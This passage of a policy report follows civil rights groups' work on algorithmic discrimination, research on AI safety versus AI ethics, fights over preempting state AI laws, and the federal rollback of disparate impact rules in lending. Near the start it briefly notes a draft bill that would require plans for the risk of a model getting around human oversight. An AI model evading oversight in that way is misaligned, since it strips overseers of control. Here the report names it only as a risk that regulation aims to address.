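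The draft's rules are very different from a discrimination test. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish their plans for handling such risks, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. These rules would not have helped Louis, because losing an apartment is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk.

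The reply is therefore a good argument against relying on discrimination law alone, but LDF has not proposed that. LDF has little reason to change its work in response, since lawyers who specialize in discrimination law have no special advantage in controlling advanced models. It is harder to say whether attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other.

### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

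Critics of AI safety have long argued that speculation about the distant future draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now, and that it suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of this claim that concerns public opinion.

They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third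 experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

If extinction stories were a distraction, people who read them should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. Mostly they did not:

| Study | Participants | Change in ratings of immediate harms after extinction headlines |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability +0.18 (scale of 1 to 5) |
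| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Impact −0.42, likelihood +0.36 (scale of 1 to 10) |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability +0.12 (scale of 1 to 5); impact +0.11, likelihood +0.07 (scale of 1 to 10) |

Only the drop of 0.42 in May supports the critics. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger June study. After the same correction, the only clear change in the table is the rise in February. Participants in every group of the June study also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

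This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias. But the experiments did not test the more important part of the critics' claim, because they did not measure funding, legislators' time or the effect of years of news coverage. A participant can rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas a foundation has a fixed budget and a congressional committee can hold only so many hearings. In comments published by the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. That is more careful than the paper's title or *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong that cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

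Civil rights proposals may compete for legislators' limited time with child protection bills as well as AI safety bills. In August 2026, a Senate committee took up several technology bills that, according to eight civil rights organizations, would protect the privacy of users under 18 but do nothing about discrimination. The organizations, which did not include LDF, called the session a missed opportunity in the Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026).

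### How rarely the researchers work together

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 presented at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped who had written papers with whom. They found that 83.1% of the links between co-authors joined people in the same field, and that 58% of the shortest paths between the fields passed through the best-connected 1% of authors.

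These figures probably exaggerate the separation. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the routes, so most of that concentration comes from the general shape of the network. About half of the researchers in the network had published work matching keywords from both fields. The study also left out preprints, where much safety research first appears. Its more modest finding is easier to trust, that 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other through five or fewer co-author links, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance.

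*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined the content of 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. It used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field's ideas. The model classed 95.4% as disengaged. It found that 32 papers attacked the other field and 59 made a serious attempt to connect the two. Attacks were relatively more common in ethics papers, and attempts to connect were more common in safety papers.

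On this evidence, the public quarrel of 2023 was unusual, and most researchers ignore the other field. They often have good reason to, since a paper on credit scoring need not discuss loss of control over AI. Advocacy groups have had a stronger incentive to cooperate, because federal officials have repeatedly tried to block the state laws that both communities value.

### The fight over state AI laws

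Federal preemption, which overrides state law, threatens both communities because states have passed both kinds of AI law. Colorado legislated against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for the most advanced models. LDF opposed a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in 2025. Supporters then tried and failed to add a ban to the annual defense bill (Leadership Conference, 2025).

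On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order required the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with laws the administration considers onerous. It did not itself cancel any state law. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) described the order's methods as indirect and advised businesses to keep complying with state rules.

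The heads of eight civil rights organizations, including LDF, the NAACP and the Leadership Conference, replied in a statement published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. They argued that only an act of Congress can preempt state law, and that the order's request for White House advisers to draft legislation was an admission of this. They also objected that the order singled out state laws on algorithmic discrimination. Nelson called sacrificing civil rights protections for the sake of AI "deeply misguided and potentially unlawful".

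In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law. The department argued that the law's provisions against algorithmic bias violate the constitutional right to equal treatment (Mak 2026, *Trump's anti-DEI movement comes for AI*). If courts accepted that argument, it could endanger other rules that require companies to examine outcomes by race. No court ruled on it, because Colorado replaced the law in May with a weaker one based on notice to consumers. The timing suggests that the lawsuit influenced this decision, but the legislature had amended the law before.

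In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, sought comment on a policy statement that would have federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency lacks that power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

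Groups from both communities have signed letters against preemption. The clearest case is Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), sent to congressional leaders that November about the defense bill. Its signers included the Leadership Conference, Data & Society and the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose founder, Timnit Gebru, is a leading critic of AI safety. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on catastrophic risk and loss of control, also signed. The letter mentioned discrimination in hiring and housing as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

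The July 2026 letter from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights to House Democrats went further in that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group focused on AI safety, signed a text that asked for bias testing and protection against disparate impact but made no demands about catastrophic risk. LDF signed neither letter, and the joint statement of December 2025 came only from civil rights organizations. These documents therefore show an alliance between safety groups and LDF's partners that does not include LDF.

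The alliance depends on how broad the proposed preemption is. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not state laws on their use. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake", and Bullock judged that it made the bill harmful on balance. Civil rights groups also had something to lose. Because a lender such as Upstart builds its own model, the draft might have blocked a state from requiring it to search for a fairer one during development.

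The bill's sponsors introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors, the only new duties it would stop states from placing on developers are those concerning catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Nat Purser, who had criticized the June draft, welcomed the change in a comment published by Capitol Releases. In November Trahan went further and proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

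That concession matters mainly to safety groups, because the July bill already exempts generally applicable laws and rules for companies that merely use AI. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a broad statutory ban less likely. The FTC's theory and the Justice Department's constitutional argument are now the greater danger for LDF, because the administration can pursue both without a vote in Congress.

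## What the coalition has changed, and what has been reversed

The Justice Department's case against Colorado is part of a wider federal retreat from disparate impact, the doctrine behind much of LDF's work on algorithms. The retreat makes the coalition's influence harder to estimate, because some of the coalition's gains depended on rules that agencies have since changed. Influence can also mean several things, each of which needs its own evidence.

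Changes in company conduct are the easiest to check. Checking one requires a record of what the company did before and after, and some evidence of why it changed, such as a settlement or the company's own explanation. To show influence on government policy, a group should be able to point to a decision that adopted its argument and is still in force. To show influence on legislation, it needs an enacted statute and a documented role in drafting or passing it. Influence on public debate is the hardest to establish, because officials and researchers may change how they discuss a subject for unrelated reasons.

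By these standards, the Upstart audit is LDF's best-documented result, because the agreement and the monitor's reports are public. But the approval figures are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether more Black applicants got loans because of the audit.

### The successes that Ford lists

The Ford Foundation set up the Table, a forum of civil rights and technology groups, and credits it with helping to change several corporate and public policies. Ford is judging its own project, and it tends to name the outcome without explaining how the Table contributed.

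Google's ban on payday-loan ads is one of the better examples of the coalition's influence. In May 2016 Google announced that it would stop running ads for loans due within 60 days and, in the United States, for loans with annual rates of 36% or more. Its announcement quoted Wade Henderson, then head of the Leadership Conference, in support of the policy. Google evidently wanted the coalition's approval, which is stronger evidence than there is for most claims of influence. But Facebook had already banned payday-loan ads in 2015, and federal regulators were about to propose their own limits on such loans, so Google had other reasons to act.

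Ford's claim about Facebook is weaker. Ford says the Table persuaded the company to address the use of ethnic data to target ads for housing, jobs and credit. The news organization ProPublica had exposed the practice in 2016. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which is not on Ford's list of members, sued Facebook in March 2018, and the ACLU filed charges over job ads that September. Facebook announced its main restrictions in March 2019 as part of settlements with these groups and others. Those settlements explain the change better than years of meetings do. The Table may have helped members such as the ACLU prepare, but that is a smaller claim than Ford's.

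The government policies on the list have had mixed results. In 2015 the Table took part in a successful campaign for federal limits on the price of prison phone calls. Phone companies sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the limits in June 2017. Congress later gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) clear authority over these prices in a law signed in January 2023. The law is named after Martha Wright-Reed, a grandmother who began her legal fight over the cost of calling her grandson about a decade before the Table existed. Ford also credits the Table with helping persuade the Justice Department to require warrants for "stingrays", devices that track cellphones, and with halting face recognition searches of driver's license photos in Vermont. Another item listed as a success, a complaint to the FCC about stingrays, is an activity rather than a result.

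Ford's main evidence of influence on public debate is the 2014 civil rights principles on big data. Ford says the principles made the issues concrete for policymakers and that discussion then moved from civil liberties toward the unequal effects of technology. The White House report that concluded the government's review in May 2014 warned that data analytics could undercut civil rights protections in housing, credit and employment. This fits the coalition's message, but the reviewers heard from many groups, and Ford says only that the principles appeared while the review was under way. Journalists and academic researchers also did much to make algorithmic bias a public issue in the following years.

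None of this reveals much about LDF, which did not sign the 2014 principles and may not yet have joined the Table when some of these changes happened.

LDF can more plausibly claim some credit for the Senate's 2025 vote against the proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws, because it signed a letter to senators beforehand. Its contribution was probably small, since many Republican governors and state attorneys general of both parties also opposed the ban and the vote was nearly unanimous. The vote kept existing state laws enforceable but added no new protections.

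### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to stop giving priority to disparate impact enforcement and directed the attorney general to begin repealing the rules behind it. The president's stated reason was that the doctrine pushes employers and other institutions to balance outcomes by race instead of judging people on merit. Agencies have carried out much of the order since:

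| Date | Agency | Action |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Justice Department | Removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money |
| Early 2026 | Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) | Proposed deleting its disparate impact rules |
| April 2026 | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Removed disparate impact from its credit rules, effective July 21 |
| June 2026 | Transportation Department | Announced that it was rescinding its disparate impact provisions |
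| July 2026 | Education Department | Rescinded its disparate impact rule for schools |

The Justice Department argued that Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers recipients of federal money, prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that its own rules had therefore gone further than the law. It changed them without first inviting public comments. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported that those two departments later rescinded their own disparate impact rules. Under the Education Department's new policy, a school rule that disproportionately harms one group of students counts as discrimination only if the harm is intentional.

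These changes matter for algorithms outside lending, such as the policing and school surveillance tools that LDF has criticized. Suppose a police department uses a federal grant to buy software that sends most patrols to Black neighborhoods. Under the old rules, residents could complain to the Justice Department about the effect, and the police would have had to justify it. Now the residents need evidence that somebody intended to discriminate. They also cannot sue over the effect alone, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals may not sue to enforce disparate impact rules under Title VI.

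Housing is better protected because the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act itself covers disparate impact, and HUD cannot change that by deleting its rules. But HUD can still bring fewer cases and offer less guidance. The administration has also proposed ending funding for a program that supports nonprofit fair housing groups, NFHA told Good Morning America.

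The CFPB's rule affects the central claim in LDF's complaint against Upstart. The bureau now reads the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as prohibiting only intentional discrimination. A neutral criterion that stands in for race can still be illegal, but only if the lender designed or applied it to help or hurt a group. LDF could show that Upstart's original college groupings disadvantaged historically Black colleges, but under the new rule it would also need evidence that Upstart intended that result.

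The rule also makes similar audits harder to negotiate, because a lender that is unlikely to lose a lawsuit has less reason to pay for a monitor to avoid one.

The CFPB made two other changes. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programs, which rules out the kind of program Upstart once proposed for disadvantaged groups. The bureau also narrowed its ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. Encouraging one group no longer counts as discouraging the others. The bureau acknowledged that lenders may leave some groups out of advertising campaigns, but said other parts of the law still prohibit discrimination before someone applies. Facebook's restrictions on targeting are company policy and do not depend on this rule, but a lender that advertises elsewhere is now freer to choose its audience.

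### Whether credit law covers disparate impact

The government's strongest argument is about the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. When the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact in housing, it relied partly on the Fair Housing Act's ban on making a home "otherwise" unavailable, wording that refers to results. The credit law has no equivalent phrase. The CFPB concluded that the text was clear enough for it to disregard the law's purpose and history.

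The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs answer this in their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). They point out that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, the 1971 case that established disparate impact. But that phrase comes from the Court's own explanation, and the employment law it was interpreting had broader wording. Their historical evidence is stronger. A Senate report on the 1976 version of the credit law cited *Griggs*, and the Federal Reserve wrote in 1977 that Congress had intended an "effects test". In 1995 and 1997, Congress also declined to pass bills that would have limited the law to intentional discrimination. Those failed bills prove little by themselves, since bills fail for many reasons. A consistent official reading that began within a year of the statute should carry more weight, although the current Supreme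 Court generally puts text first.

The second dispute concerns race-conscious decisions. The CFPB argues that fear of disparate-impact liability encourages lenders to balance outcomes by race, which may violate the Constitution. The National Fair Housing Alliance and its fellow plaintiffs reply that the bureau found no example of such balancing in lending over five decades. They cite *Inclusive Communities*, in which the Court said that proper limits on disparate-impact liability avoid serious constitutional questions. They also describe ordinary changes that lenders made because of the doctrine, such as how they treat non-taxable income or criminal records.

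Algorithms make this dispute harder. A lender searching for a less discriminatory model, as the monitor did at Upstart, compares results by race and may choose a model partly because of that comparison. Every applicant then goes through the same model, which never receives the applicant's race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had passed, but it added that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to all groups before giving it. By analogy, choosing a fairer model before scoring applicants is easier to defend than changing their results afterward. Courts have not yet decided how far this analogy applies, and a judge who objects to any use of racial statistics could reject it.

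The plaintiffs go too far when they say that removing barriers helps all borrowers "without disadvantaging anyone". That can be true when a lender drops a pointless requirement. But replacing one model with another changes many scores, so some applicants whom the old model would have approved may be denied.

The CFPB also predicts that lenders will experiment more and may widen access to credit once they no longer fear disparate impact claims. The plaintiffs reply that the bureau gave no examples of policies that such fear had prevented. They cite a comment in which the Innovation Council, a business group whose members include Upstart, Block and Chime, called disparate impact a "pro-innovation framework". The audit may not explain the group's position, since Upstart is only one of its members and companies that already test their models have an interest in keeping a familiar standard.

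The CFPB accepted that some consumers may be refused credit or pay more because of its rule, and pointed to protections in other laws such as the Fair Housing Act. Those protections do little for someone seeking a personal loan unrelated to housing. Lenders that offer both mortgages and personal loans may also have to follow different standards for each. According to the plaintiffs, comments from banks and other businesses suggested that lenders might stop looking for disparities, for fear that the bureau would treat efforts to fix them as discrimination.

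### Two lawsuits against the CFPB

NFHA sued the CFPB in Washington on May 27, 2026, together with the California nonprofit Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. BLDS, a statistics firm, had worked on the Upstart monitor's team. The monitor, Relman Colfax, represents the plaintiffs with two other legal organizations, according to Public Citizen's *Groups Sue CFPB to Block Dismantling of Fair and Affordable Credit Protections*. Some of the people who tested Upstart's model are therefore now defending the law that gave lenders a reason to pay for such tests.

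Algorithms are prominent in the National Fair Housing Alliance's case. The plaintiffs argue that automated models now determine who sees credit offers, who gets approved and at what price, and that these models can reproduce past discrimination reflected in their data. They also warn of "digital redlining", in which lenders use online data to steer some people toward worse products or exclude them.

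SolasAI, which licenses software that looks for disparities in lending models and suggests alternatives, says some clients cut their spending and others paused negotiations in anticipation of the rule. It also says it had to delay raising capital. BLDS says its clients have cut back too. Neither company gives amounts, and both had an incentive to describe their losses in strong terms, because plaintiffs in federal court must show that they have suffered harm. If the claims are accurate, much of the testing depended on legal risk, and lenders will do less of it without that risk.

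The plaintiffs also object to how the CFPB made the rule. The bureau allowed 32 days for comments, received about 64,000 and changed nothing in its proposal. The plaintiffs also argue that Russell Vought is serving unlawfully as the bureau's acting director. A court could strike down the rule on either ground without deciding whether credit law covers disparate impact, which would leave the CFPB free to try to issue the rule again.

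A decision is unlikely soon. The law firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor noted that the plaintiffs did not ask Judge Beryl Howell to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and that written arguments continue until January 12, 2027. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later invalidates it, so a lender may never be held liable for disparities that its model causes in the meantime.

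LDF became involved on October 29, when it and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) filed a second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on behalf of the National Urban League, one of the Table's original members, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations. The suit challenges the same three changes to the credit rules. In NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), the center's Odette Williamson said that credit discrimination persists "in the age of AI-enhanced financial products". LDF's John Fowler spoke about barriers to credit in general and did not mention algorithms. LDF is defending the doctrine for all lending, and a win would restore LDF's legal basis for challenging models like Upstart's.

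Suing risks a Supreme Court ruling that the credit law does not cover disparate impact. Only Congress could undo that ruling, whereas a future administration can reverse a CFPB rule. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side in the first case to appeal and thinks the dispute will probably reach the Court, whose conservative majority may agree with the CFPB. But leaving the rule unchallenged would have given up the protection immediately, and other litigants could have brought the question to the Court anyway.

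### Support from the states and Congress

On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance confirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable and that their offices would continue to enforce them. The guidance covers housing, lending, employment, education and health care, according to NFHA (2026), which welcomed it. It gives companies in those states a reason to keep checking their systems. But guidance only explains existing law, and people in other states will depend on officials who may take a different view.

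State rules also face challenges in court. New Jersey adopted its own disparate impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association, a lenders' trade group, asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that lenders can comply only by making race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This argument resembles the CFPB's constitutional objection, so a ruling for the lenders could threaten similar rules in other states.

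In Congress, the coalition's allies want to write disparate impact into AI law. Senator Edward Markey reintroduced the AI Civil Rights Act in December 2025. The bill would prohibit algorithms that cause unjustified disparities in important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. It would also require independent evaluations before and after companies start using these systems. The Leadership Conference made a similar request in its July 2026 letter to House Democrats, which LDF did not sign.

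Congress has not passed the bill, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when a new Congress begins in January 2027. A statute that explicitly named disparate impact would settle the argument about wording that now threatens the credit rules, but the constitutional objection would remain because a statute cannot override the Constitution.
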